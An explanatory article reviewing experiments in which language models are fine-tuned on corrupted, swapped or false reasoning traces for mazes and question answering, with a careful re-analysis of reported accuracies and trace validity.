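# Training language models on corrupted or meaningless reasoning traces

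## What a reasoning trace is and the ways to corrupt one in training

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question, and they tend to get more mathematics, programming and planning problems right when they do. Developers usually train them to do this on examples that contain a question, followed by the steps and the answer. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models on examples whose steps they deliberately corrupted. They put random digits into the arithmetic, shuffled the passages, swapped in the solution to a different problem, or replaced all the steps with dots. In several of these experiments, the models still answered about as well as models trained on correct steps. This is surprising if models use the steps to work out the answer, and it matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its steps.

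A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A selection rule picks one and appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text. A *reasoning trace*, also known as a chain of thought, is the stretch of tokens between the question and the final answer. With *q* for the question, *t* for the trace and *a* for the answer, the probability of a whole response is

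p(t, a | q) = p(t | q) × p(a | q, t)

and each factor is in turn a product over single tokens, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. The answer comes out of the same computation as the trace, except that by then the trace is part of the input. If the trace contains "36 − 20 = 16", the model can copy the 16. It can also pass over the trace and compute the answer from the question, which is still in the input too. Accuracy alone does not reveal which of these happened.

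In *Position*, a paper that objects to describing these tokens as thoughts, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) count only the raw tokens as the reasoning trace. They exclude the tidied summary that some products display in its place. They also exclude tool calls, the commands a model sends to outside programs, which the receiving program must be able to interpret. The word "reasoning" is a convention and doesn't establish what the tokens do.

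### How models learn to write traces

*Supervised fine-tuning* takes an existing model and trains it further on example outputs that someone supplies. At each token of an example, the procedure checks how probable the model made that token, given everything before it, and adjusts the model's weights to make it more probable. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is for one example

loss = −Σ log p(tᵢ | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − Σ log p(aⱼ | q, t, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

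where the left-hand sum runs over the trace and the right-hand sum over the answer. Tokens normally count equally, so with a trace of 2,000 tokens and an answer of five, the answer supplies about a quarter of one per cent of the terms. A model that trains on corrupted traces therefore learns, above all, to write corrupted traces. It also learns to put the right answer after them, since that is what the examples contain. At test time nobody supplies a trace, and the answer follows whatever the model has just written.

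The examples may come from people, from a search algorithm that logs its own steps, or from another model. *Distillation* means fine-tuning a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher, and it can work with little data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 17,000 examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Dataset builders commonly keep a teacher's trace if its final answer matches the known solution, without checking the steps, so even the "correct" traces in a distillation experiment may contain mistakes.

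*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* needs no supplied traces because the model generates its own. A checker marks the final answers, and the update makes sequences with correct final answers more probable, whatever their traces contain. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) points out that the training of R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, gave a wrong trace that reached the right answer the same reward as a sound one. In *process supervision*, the alternative, people or a model trained on their judgements grade the intermediate steps.

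Two measurements follow from this split. *Answer accuracy* is the share of test problems with a correct final answer. *Trace validity* is whether every step is correct for the problem at hand, and it means little without a stated way of checking. A program can check the log of a search algorithm line by line, while pages of informal English allow no such test. (*Legibility*, how easily a person can follow a trace, is a separate matter again, since a false trace can read very smoothly.)

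A final answer can be accurate when its trace is invalid, even without any corruption. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 decode seven-letter words in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The trace decoded one letter per line, and the final answer put the letters together. With a shift of 13 and common words, the letters in the trace spelled the wrong word but the final answer was right in 55 cases out of 100. A shift of 13 is by far the most frequent one on the internet, and the researchers suspect that memorised text gave GPT-4 a direct route from question to answer. An answer is *decoupled* if it would stay the same when the content of the trace changed. These 55 answers may be decoupled, but only an experiment that changes the trace could confirm it.

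### What a corruption destroys

A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many are left? The table gives a correct training example for this problem, then one example of each kind of damage.

| What the corruption destroys | Trace in the training example | Answer in the training example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct trace) | 3 trays of 12 make 3 × 12 = 36 rolls. Selling 20 leaves 36 − 20 = 16. | 16 |
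| Local content | 3 trays of 12 make 3 × 12 = 81 rolls. Selling 20 leaves 47 − 20 = 59. | 16 |
| Order of steps | Selling 20 leaves 36 − 20 = 16. 3 trays of 12 make 3 × 12 = 36 rolls. | 16 |
| Relevance to the problem | A train covers 60 × 4 = 240 km in 4 hours. Another 15 km makes 240 + 15 = 255. | 16 |
| Final correctness | 3 trays of 12 make 3 × 12 = 36 rolls. Selling 20 leaves 36 − 20 = 14. | 14 |
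| All content | . . . . . . . . . . . . | 16 |

Local content means the digits and facts inside a step. Corrupting it can produce nonsense, such as random digits, or a fluent but false statement. Shuffling the steps leaves each one true and changes only their order. This does little damage to a two-step trace but a lot to one that runs for pages and includes abandoned approaches and backtracking.

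A *swapped trace* is a well-formed trace that belongs to a different problem. For example, the question about rolls might be paired with a flawless solution to the train problem. Nothing in that trace is relevant to the rolls, so a model could work out the answer, 16, only from the question. *Filler tokens*, such as dots, remove even the appearance of a solution and leave only extra positions between the question and the answer.

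Traces that end in a wrong answer are the exception in the table because their training target is wrong. Much of such a trace may still be correct, as it is here up to the last subtraction.

These kinds of corruption overlap more than the table suggests. Li and colleagues separate "content" (digits, wrong answers, stock phrases such as "wait") from "structure", which they disturb by shuffling, deleting or inserting steps. But randomising digits also breaks the links between steps. In the example above, the 81 that ends one line should also begin the next, but that line begins with 47. Li and colleagues also varied the amount of corruption, randomising 20%, 50%, 70% or all of the digits and moving a third, two thirds or all of the steps, so a statement that a model "tolerates wrong numbers" needs to include the percentage of digits randomised.

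### Prompts, training data and the model's own output

A researcher can corrupt a trace in a prompt, in training data, or in the model's own output at test time. In a prompt, the corrupted traces are in a few worked examples before the test question, and the model's weights don't change. In training data, there are thousands of examples, and training on them changes the weights. At test time, the researcher edits or empties the trace the model is writing for the test question to see whether the answer changes. The experiments that began in 2024 are about training data, but people often cite results from prompts or altered outputs as if they were also evidence about training on corrupted traces.

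Even within one task, errors in the prompt's worked example can be harmless while removing the content from the model's own trace eliminates the trace's benefit. In the cipher study, Prabhakar and colleagues spoiled the worked example either by putting random letters in its steps or by describing a shift of 13 and demonstrating a shift of 14. GPT-4 did about as well as before. They then told GPT-4 to work out each decoded letter silently and write an asterisk in its place. Accuracy fell from an average of 32% with a normal trace to roughly its level with no trace, which was zero for most shifts. This drop may not occur in a model trained to use empty steps.

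Researchers first tested corrupted reasoning in prompts. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, wrote arithmetic examples whose steps did not lead to their answers. With these in the prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 solved 39.5% of a set of grade-school word problems, against 48.5% with valid examples and 15.4% with no steps. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, got a similar result from false equations with Google's PaLM-62B (24.4%, against 27.4% with true equations and 10.1% with no steps). But when they asked whether sentences about sport were plausible, false facts in the examples cut accuracy from 93.7% to 46.0%, far below the 71.1% the model reached with no steps. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested one model, Codex, on 23 hard tasks. On average, invalid examples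 did almost as well as valid ones and better than examples with only answers, though results varied widely between tasks. They also found errors in at least three of the supposedly valid prompts already in general use. The main contrary result comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*. They shuffled the steps between the examples in a prompt, so that each question appeared with another question's solution, and accuracy on simple word problems fell from 91.7% to 43.8%. The same model scored 78.7% with no examples, only the instruction to think step by step.

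These findings contradict each other less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues also tried examples whose steps concerned different people, objects and numbers from those in the question, and accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no steps. So in prompts, bad logic did limited harm on most tasks if the steps were about the right problem, but steps about the wrong problem did a lot of harm even when their logic was good. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the questions but kept each solution with its own answer, accuracy fell only to 73.8%, compared with 17.0% when they shuffled the answers. The link between steps and answer seems to have mattered more than the link between question and steps.

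None of this predicts what training will do. Wang and colleagues found that when their model answered correctly after seeing invalid examples, its steps were almost always valid, not copies of the bad logic. They conclude that the model could already do this sort of arithmetic from its original training, and that the examples mainly showed it what format to use. Fine-tuning on thousands of corrupted traces makes it harder, if not impossible, for the model to ignore the bad logic, because the loss rewards it for writing the corrupted text itself.

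### Measuring how much of the benefit survives

Experiments on different models and tests need a common scale. A convenient one is *retained gain*, the share of the improvement from correct traces that survives when the traces are corrupted:

retained gain = (corrupted − baseline) / (correct − baseline)

Each term is an answer accuracy. A value of 100% means that the corrupted traces did as well as the correct ones, and 0% means that they did no better than the baseline. For the arithmetic prompts of Wang and colleagues, retained gain is (39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4), or 73%. Their paper reports that invalid examples achieve "over 80-90%" of normal performance, but this is the ratio of the two scores without the baseline subtracted. That makes the invalid examples look better, since even examples with no steps achieve 32% by the same measure. Retained gain can also be negative, and is −111%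 for the sports questions of Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh.

The baseline is easy to choose for prompts, but training experiments have two candidates. One is the *untuned model*, before fine-tuning, and the other is a model after *answer-only training*, which uses the same questions and answers without traces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untuned model scores 20%, answer-only training raises it to 50%, corrupted traces also raise it to 50%, and correct traces raise it to 60%. The retained gain is 75% relative to the untuned model, which makes corrupted traces look nearly as good as correct ones, but it is zero relative to answer-only training, because the questions and answers alone produce the same score. Answer-only training is therefore the better baseline for judging what traces contribute. It is effectively the only one for a model that starts from random weights, like those of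 Valmeekam and colleagues, since an untrained network solves essentially nothing.

The choice of baseline can also shift the result the other way. Li and colleagues have no strict answer-only run, but in one variant they deleted every step of the trace and kept the written solution after it. That model averaged 49.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, below the untuned model's 56.7%. Training on correct traces gave 66.3%, and training on fully shuffled traces gave 56.1%. The retained gain from shuffled traces is therefore −6% when measured from the untuned model, meaning none of the gain survived, but 39% when measured from the solution-only model.

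When correct traces bring no improvement, the denominator is zero and retained gain is undefined. A small denominator makes retained gain unreliable. In the same set of experiments, correct traces raised the score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 40.0%. The test has 30 problems, so this is a difference of seven problems, and one lucky guess changes retained gain by 14 percentage points. If correct traces lower accuracy, the denominator is negative, and a corruption that lowers accuracy even more has a retained gain above 100%. In these cases, only the raw accuracies are useful.

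## Mazes: search traces taken from the wrong problem

When Zhang and colleagues paired the questions in a prompt with other questions' solutions, accuracy on simple word problems roughly halved. Valmeekam and colleagues created the same kind of mismatch in training data for half a million mazes, and accuracy went up slightly. Mazes suit this experiment because a search through one leaves a log, or trace, that a program can check. It is easy to read too much into the result, because when the same researchers repeated the experiment with a larger, pretrained model in an appendix, swapped traces did no better than no traces at all.

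### A* search as text

The traces come from A* (pronounced "A star"), an algorithm from 1968 that finds a shortest route. It keeps an open list of cells that it has discovered but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells that it has finished with. For every cell *n* it works out

g(n) = moves from the start to n

h(n) = |x of n − x of goal| + |y of n − y of goal|

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

The second quantity, *h*, is the number of moves that would remain if there were no walls, so *f* is an optimistic estimate of the length of the whole route through *n*. In each round, A* closes the open cell with the lowest *f* and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal. Because *h* never overestimates the remaining distance, the route it has found is a shortest one.

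An example maze is a three-by-three grid with (0,0) in the bottom left corner. The start is (0,0), the goal is (2,0), and a wall fills the cell between them, (1,0).

| Round | Cell closed | Its f | Cells added to the open list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | 0 + 2 = 2 | (0,1) with f = 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 2 | (0,1) | 4 | (1,1) with f = 2 + 2 = 4, and (0,2) with f = 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 3 | (1,1) | 4 | (2,1) with f = 3 + 1 = 4, and (1,2) with f = 3 + 3 = 6 |
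| 4 | (2,1) | 4 | (2,0) with f = 4 + 0 = 4, and (2,2) with f = 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 5 | (2,0), the goal | 4 | none |

To turn the search into text, the program prints a line whenever it adds a cell to a list. Round 2 becomes "close 0 1 c1 c3", "create 1 1 c2 c2", "create 0 2 c2 c4", where the numbers after the two *c*'s are *g* and *h*. Each operation takes five tokens. The answer, called the plan, follows the log and here is up, right, right, down.

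The plan is not explicit in the log. Recovering it requires starting at the goal and stepping back through closed neighbours whose *g* falls by one each time, so a model still has some work to do even with a perfect trace in its input.

Lehnert and colleagues had trained models called Searchformer on A* logs in this format in 2024. A follow-up, Dualformer, randomly dropped parts of the log during training, and in some examples all of it. Both studies measured whether the plans were correct but did not check the traces.

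### The checker

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that replays a model's trace in order, keeps its own open and closed lists, and records the first operation that breaks the rules. In the small maze above, a trace would fail if it created (1,0), which is a wall, or if it created (2,2) straight after closing (0,1), since the two cells aren't adjacent. It would also fail if it closed a cell that was not on the open list, closed the same cell twice, or never closed the goal. Text that doesn't parse into operations fails before the replay begins. The program has a separate category for traces that follow all the rules but are followed by a plan that doesn't match the trace.

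Each trace is marked either valid or invalid. One wrong digit in a log of several hundred operations makes the trace invalid, just as gibberish would, so an "invalid" trace can still contain most of a correct search.

A separate test checks whether the plan is correct, meaning that it leads from start to goal through free cells. When the researchers ran both tests on the original Searchformer models (15 million to 175 million parameters), they found a significant number of correct plans after invalid traces.

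### Three models trained from scratch

For their own models, they used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, and cut its vocabulary to the 944 tokens that mazes require. This left about 380 million parameters, which they initialized randomly.

The training set had 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, generated with Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two free cells. Training ran for 250,000 steps of eight examples each, or four passes through the data.

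One model was trained only on mazes and plans (answer-only training). A second was trained with the correct A* log between the maze and the plan. A third was trained on swapped traces. The researchers shuffled the logs among the mazes, so each maze and its correct plan came with the log of a search through a different maze, with a different start and goal.

On 1,000 new Wilson mazes, answer-only training gave an accuracy of 10.0%, correct traces gave 79.9%, and swapped traces gave 83.3%. The checker passed none of the swapped model's traces. With answer-only training as the baseline,

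retained gain = (83.3 − 10.0) / (79.9 − 10.0) = 105%

so the whole benefit survived. The swapped model's lead of 3.4 points is less secure than its 73-point improvement over answer-only training. With 1,000 test mazes, sampling error alone would produce a lead of that size in one direction or the other about one time in twenty, and that doesn't count the variation between training runs.

The swapped model's lead varied widely in results from an early version of the paper. With 50,000 training mazes, the three models scored 4.0%, 50.1% and 51.6%. Another set of models, trained for 200,000 steps, scored 3.3%, 31.9% and 70.3%. The swapped model led each time, by 1.5 to 38 points. It is reasonable to conclude that swapped traces did at least as well as correct ones on these mazes, but not to put a number on how much better they did.

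### Unfamiliar mazes

The researchers also tested on mazes from four other generators. Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search (DFS) also produce single-route mazes, but their corridors have different shapes. The "drunkard's walk" carves open areas by wandering at random. The Searchformer-style generator scatters walls at random across a grid.

In the early version, the correct-trace model's accuracy fell to 30.8% on DFS mazes and 2.5% on Drunkard mazes, while the swapped model scored 41.7% and 26.0%. Both solved almost none of the Searchformer-style grids (0% and 0.2%). The researchers then trained new models on Searchformer-style grids and repeated the whole comparison from different random starting weights. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

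| Test mazes | Correct traces, run 1 | Swapped traces, run 1 | Correct traces, run 2 | Swapped traces, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchformer-style (as in training) | 56.2 | 89.1 | 64.9 | 86.8 |
| Drunkard | 62.1 | 95.4 | 66.3 | 87.8 |
| Kruskal | 44.6 | 51.0 | 44.3 | 54.9 |
| Wilson | 40.8 | 45.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| DFS | 19.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 30.7 |

The swapped model won all ten comparisons. A third swapped model, trained on a different random shuffle of the same logs, also beat the first correct-trace model everywhere, with 92.5% on Drunkard mazes and 42.8% on Wilson mazes. Two runs are too few to justify the appendix's description of the result as "statistically robust", because a single model's score can move by almost nine points between runs. But the swapped models consistently scored higher, and the two widest gaps are much larger than nine points.

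Valmeekam and colleagues take these results to mean that models trained on corrupted traces generalise better. But the first row of the table shows that the swapped model was already ahead on the kind of maze both models trained on, by 33 points in one run and 22 in the other. Its lead on Drunkard mazes was about the same, so that lead may not reflect better generalisation.

### Mixing correct and swapped traces

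Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve as the share of swapped traces in the training data rose. Models trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes scored 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% at half and 60.0% at three quarters, and did better when the traces were all correct or all swapped. Accuracy should have fallen steadily if valid traces were what made the models accurate, and stayed level if the content of the traces made no difference.

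The dip is weak evidence that some of these models use the content of their traces. A model that always ignored its trace should do no worse when trained on a mixture. But a model that sometimes relies on the trace would have to learn to get the plan from either the trace or the maze, and when to use each, because a trace that looks good might be about the wrong maze.

The traces of the half-swapped model fit this reading. Only half of its training traces were valid, but 81.2% of its correct answers on Wilson mazes came with valid traces. Either it wrote valid traces more than half the time, or it was more likely to answer correctly when its trace was valid.

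### After reinforcement learning

The next experiment added a stage of outcome-based reinforcement learning using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used to train DeepSeek-R1. For each maze, the model generates a group of 16 responses, and the reward for each depends only on its plan. The update then makes responses with rewards above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

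After 140 steps, the correct-trace model had improved from 79.9% to 89.6% on Wilson mazes, and the swapped model from 83.3% to 99.5%. Starting from irrelevant traces seems to have helped. Among the models trained on mixtures, those with more swapped traces also finished higher: 82.5% with a quarter swapped, 87.9% with half and 91.2% with three quarters. Their order at the start was the reverse.

Trace validity rose in some models and fell in others. In the three-quarter-swapped model, the share of right answers with a valid trace fell from 30.3% to 13.2%. In the quarter-swapped model it rose from 84.9% to 91.9%, even though the appendix describes validity as flat or decreasing. For the model trained entirely on correct traces of Wilson mazes, the share of all responses that passed the checker rose from 42.6% to 47.8%, pooled over the five kinds of test maze. For its counterpart trained on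 Searchformer-style grids, it rose from 39.7% to 41.8% after 70 steps, then fell to 32.8% after 140.

The kinds of errors that last model made also changed. Malformed traces fell from 31.1% of responses to 21.7%, while traces that closed a cell not on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. Some of this may be an artefact, since the checker looks for malformed text first and never replays a trace that contains any, so it finds other errors only when the formatting is correct. This can't explain the fall in fully valid traces. That fall is what one would expect from a reward that ignores the steps, because it lets validity drift either way without correcting it.

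### How closely valid traces and right answers go together

Valmeekam and colleagues argue from these results that trace validity and answer accuracy are only loosely connected, and they advise against relying on traces for safety monitoring. Their swapped models show that a model can learn to answer well without valid traces, but the figures for the models trained on correct traces suggest a close connection.

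On Wilson mazes, 97.7% of the correct-trace model's right answers came with valid traces, so less than 2% of its responses combined a right answer with an invalid trace. This doesn't show how often a valid trace led to a wrong answer, but that can be calculated from the published figures for the model trained on Searchformer-style grids. Averaged over the five test sets of the first run, 44.7% of its responses had a right plan, 39.7% had a valid trace, and 38.7% had both. The plan was therefore right about 97% of the time when the trace was valid and about 10% of the time when it was invalid.

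The checker's definitions slightly exaggerate this contrast, because a legal search followed by a mismatched plan counts as invalid. Such responses made up 6.7% of the total. If they are moved to the valid group, and all of their plans were wrong, the contrast is still 83% against 11%, which few people would call loose. The mismatches do support the researchers' view, since roughly one legal search in seven led to a plan that did not follow from it.

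None of this proves that the valid traces caused the right answers, because a difficult maze could cause errors in the trace and the plan separately. The swapped model manages without relevant traces, but it is a different network with a different training history, so we also can't infer that the correct-trace model ignores its own.

The repeat run probably does not contradict the strong association, although some of its reported validity figures are much lower. For the correct-trace model on Wilson mazes, the appendix gives validity "within valid plans" as 89.0% in the first run and 42.6% in the second. But in the second run, validity is slightly below accuracy on every test set: 42.6 against 43.3, 43.6 against 44.3, 18.7 against 20.6, 62.3 against 66.3, and 58.9 against 64.9. The second set of figures most likely uses all responses as the denominator. If so, dividing by accuracy gives the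 validity within valid plans, which is between 91% and 98%, slightly higher than in the first run.

The malformed traces matter more for the comparison between correct and swapped training. Among the models trained on Wilson mazes, 35.8% of the correct-trace model's responses contained text that did not parse as search operations, against 10.1% for the swapped model. For the models trained on Searchformer-style grids, the figures were 31.1% and 4.5%. This difference could account for the swapped models' entire lead. Over the five test sets, the swapped Searchformer-style model averaged 62.1% accuracy, against 44.7% for the correct-trace model. If no malformed trace led to a right plan, both models were right in 65% of the responses with well-formed traces.

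This calculation is rough. The correct-trace model may fail mostly on mazes that need a long search, which would leave the easier mazes and make the comparison favor it. Still, the calculation suggests a less surprising explanation for the gap than valid reasoning doing harm. A correct-trace model has to write a log that fits the given maze, and it may lose the format altogether on a strange or difficult one. A swapped model can write the same sort of log for any maze, so it is less likely to lose the format.

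### Trace length

*Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), a companion study from the same group, tested a model trained on correct traces of 500,000 Wilson mazes. The model solved 80% of new Wilson mazes, but found a valid plan for only five of 100 grids with no walls. On some of the easiest grids, it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a valid answer.

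Their target was the common assumption that a longer trace means a harder problem. They measured difficulty by the number of operations that A* needs, and found that the model's trace length followed it on mazes similar to the training mazes and lost touch with it on others. Valmeekam and colleagues put numbers on this. For their Wilson-trained model, the rank correlation between its trace lengths and those of A* was 0.98 on Wilson mazes and 0.02 on Searchformer-style grids. (Rank correlation compares only the order of the lengths. The ordinary correlation on Wilson mazes was a modest 0.40, which is what a few runaway traces among many accurate ones would produce.)

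Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it requires. This seems right for unfamiliar mazes. On familiar mazes, however, the rank correlation of 0.98 means that the length of the model's traces closely tracked the length of the search. An empty grid may look trivial to a person, but it is very unlike the training data of a model trained only on mazes with corridors. It may also require a long A* search, because without walls every cell in the rectangle between start and goal has the same *f*, and A* may close a great many of them depending on how the program breaks ties.

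### The same experiment with a pretrained model

Small networks trained only on mazes differ greatly from the models people use, so Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B-base in the appendix mentioned at the start of this section. This is an open model with about 8 billion parameters and ordinary pretraining on text. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, again with four passes through the data, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The logs were now in English, with one sentence for each cell added to the open or closed list. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

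| Test mazes | Untuned model | Answer-only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 1.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Kruskal | 1.5 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| DFS | 1.3 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Drunkard | 14.5 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

The swapped model far outperformed the untuned one while its traces remained invalid. The researchers suggest from these preliminary results that their findings can extend to pretrained models. But answer-only training produced the same improvement without any traces, and on Wilson mazes it left almost no room for traces to improve the result.

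DFS mazes are more informative because answer-only training left room to improve. Correct traces raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%, and every right answer came with a valid trace. Swapped traces lowered accuracy to 76.6%. They retained 77% of the gain from correct traces when measured against the untuned model, but −8% when measured against answer-only training. Traces helped on these mazes when they were the right ones for the problem, which is the opposite of the result for the small models.

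On Drunkard mazes, the pretrained model scored eight points lower when trained on correct traces than when trained on answers only, and 23 points lower when trained on swapped traces. Swapped traces therefore gave a score 15 points below correct ones, whereas in the first run of the small Searchformer-style models they gave a score 33 points above. Corrupted traces don't always lead to better generalisation.

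The validity figures may explain why correct traces helped on one unfamiliar kind of maze and hurt on another. On DFS mazes, the pretrained model could still search correctly. On Drunkard mazes, only 33.7% of its right answers came with a valid trace, so it had often made errors in the trace before it reached the plan. Perhaps a habit of searching first helps only when the model can search correctly, and otherwise hurts. The Searchformer-style grids don't fit this explanation well, since correct traces gave a small gain there even though only 6.6% of the right answers came with a valid trace. But accuracy on those grids was only 6.0%, so there is little success to explain.

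The researchers note that Qwen may have seen maze problems in pretraining and only needed to learn the answer format. That would explain the 99.7% and make the Wilson column of little use for judging traces. It would not explain the DFS result, where answer-only training left a fifth of the mazes unsolved and only correct traces closed the gap.

The two experiments also don't show why their results differed. The pretrained model was about twenty times larger, learned from a tenth as many mazes, read and wrote English, and was trained with LoRA, which limits how the weights can change. Any of these differences could matter. A model trained on swapped traces has to find the route from the question itself. Qwen3-8B learned to do that from mazes and plans alone. The small model, trained on ten times as many mazes of the same kind, reached 10% that way, and reached 83% only when its training examples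 also contained searches through the wrong maze.

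## Question answering: false intermediate steps with correct answers

When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on mazes, training on questions and answers alone produced most of the improvement. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), from the same group, found something similar with questions in ordinary English. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, they fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions about a passage, training some of them on deliberately false intermediate steps. On one dataset, two small models did better when trained on false steps than on true ones. But true steps clearly improved on answer-only training in just one of the paper's seven comparisons, so there was usually no benefit that could be lost by making the steps false.

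### Building a false trace

In open-book question answering, the question comes with a passage that contains the answer. One of the datasets, CoTemp QA, asks which facts about a person held at the same time. In the paper's main example, the passage lists ten facts about Morus Hasratyan, and the question asks who else he worked for while at Haigazian University. He worked there from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975, because it is the only other job that covers those years.

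The researchers split the problem into two steps. The classification step names the relation between the two periods, which in CoTemp is "equal", "overlap", "during" or "mix". Here it is "during", because the university job began and ended within the period of the museum job. The retrieval step copies the fact that answers the question. A program puts the relation and the fact into a fixed template, with one sentence for each, and the answer comes after them.

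To make a false trace, the program selects a wrong relation and a wrong fact but leaves the answer unchanged. For the Haigazian question, the trace might give the relation as "equal" and the fact as Hasratyan's job at a Lisbon university from 1957 to 1960, but the answer after it would still be the History Museum of Armenia.

This is milder than the swapped traces in the maze experiments, because the false fact comes from the right passage and concerns the right person. In another way it is harsher. A correct trace here contains the answer, and the model only has to copy the employer's name from the retrieved sentence. A false trace has another employer's name in the same place, so a model that copied it would get the question wrong. (A trace that is always wrong does carry a little information, since it rules out one of the facts.)

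The template also makes the traces easy to check. A trace is valid if it names the right relation and retrieves the right fact. The researchers checked traces this way instead of asking another language model to judge them, because the judge's mistakes would have made the comparison less reliable.

After training on false traces, the smaller of the two main models gave the relation in the Haigazian question as "overlap" and cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, but still gave the right answer. The larger model, after training on correct traces, retrieved the right fact but called the relation "equal", so its trace is also invalid.

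### Accuracy on three datasets

The two main models were Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with roughly 1.7 billion and 1 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them with a form of LoRA for three passes through the data. Besides CoTemp (3,798 training and 950 test questions), they used two other datasets. Microsoft's MARCO contains real Bing queries with long web passages, and they took 5,000 queries for training and 1,000 for testing. Facebook's bAbI contains very short artificial stories that test simple deduction, counting and similar skills, with 3,773 training and 376 test questions. They ran the larger Llama-3.1-8B only on CoTemp. The table gives answer accuracies in per cent.

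| Dataset and model | Untuned | Answer-only | Correct traces | False traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4 | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.7 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
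| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

On CoTemp, Qwen scored 11 points higher when trained on false traces than on correct ones. Measured from the untuned model, false traces retained 124% of the gain from correct traces. But correct traces lowered accuracy by more than seven points compared with answer-only training, so against that baseline there was no gain to retain.

It is also unclear whether false traces helped. Training on them beat answer-only training by 3.6 points for Qwen and 0.9 for the small Llama. The CoTemp accuracies appear to be unweighted averages over the four question types (60.33% of 950 isn't a whole number), and one type has only 87 test questions. Chance alone could therefore produce a lead of three or four points, but it is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap between false and correct traces.

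Part of that gap comes from strict marking. Some CoTemp questions have several right answers, and accuracy gives no credit for an incomplete list. On F1, which gives partial credit, Qwen scored 76.5 when trained on false traces and 70.6 when trained on correct ones. The correct-trace model scored lower mostly because it left out right answers. The share of right answers it listed was seven points lower than the false-trace model's, while the share of its listed answers that were right was only three points lower.

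Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the structure of the traces and ignored their meaning, since correct and false traces share one template. They expect the same result from false traces with only one wrong label or fact, but did not test this. If the template were useful, both kinds of trace should beat answer-only training, but on CoTemp all three models did worse with correct traces than with answers alone.

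The researchers describe the result for the 8-billion-parameter Llama as consistent with their main findings, but the order of the three conditions changed. Training on false traces scored highest with both small models and lowest with the large one, where all three scores were within four points. As with the small models, training on correct traces did not improve on answer-only training.

On bAbI, models trained only on answers scored higher than models trained on either correct or false traces. The small Llama also scored eight points lower with false traces than with correct ones, a difference of 31 questions, so false steps harmed one of the two models on this dataset.

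Correct traces produced a sizeable benefit only for Qwen on MARCO, where they raised accuracy from 3.4% with answer-only training to 26.3%. False traces produced 74% of that gain. The 3.4% is hard to believe, so this result isn't good evidence for the researchers' view. With the same answer-only training, the small Llama reached 33.4% on MARCO, and Qwen itself reached 60.3% and 97.9% on the other two datasets. Something specific to Qwen on MARCO seems to have gone wrong, perhaps in the answer format or the scoring, and the paper doesn't explain it. If answer-only Qwen had matched the smaller Llama, both kinds of trace would have appeared to lower accuracy.

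It isn't surprising that traces add so little on these tasks. The CoTemp traces average about 34 to 46 tokens and contain nothing to calculate. Everything in the retrieval step is already in the passage, so a pretrained model can find the right employer there without first copying out the sentence. A maze log, by contrast, records hundreds of operations whose results are not in the question. Models may also learn poorly from the fixed template. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports that on CoTemp, both correct and false template traces did worse than summaries and explanations of traces from DeepSeek-R1.

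### How false the false traces were

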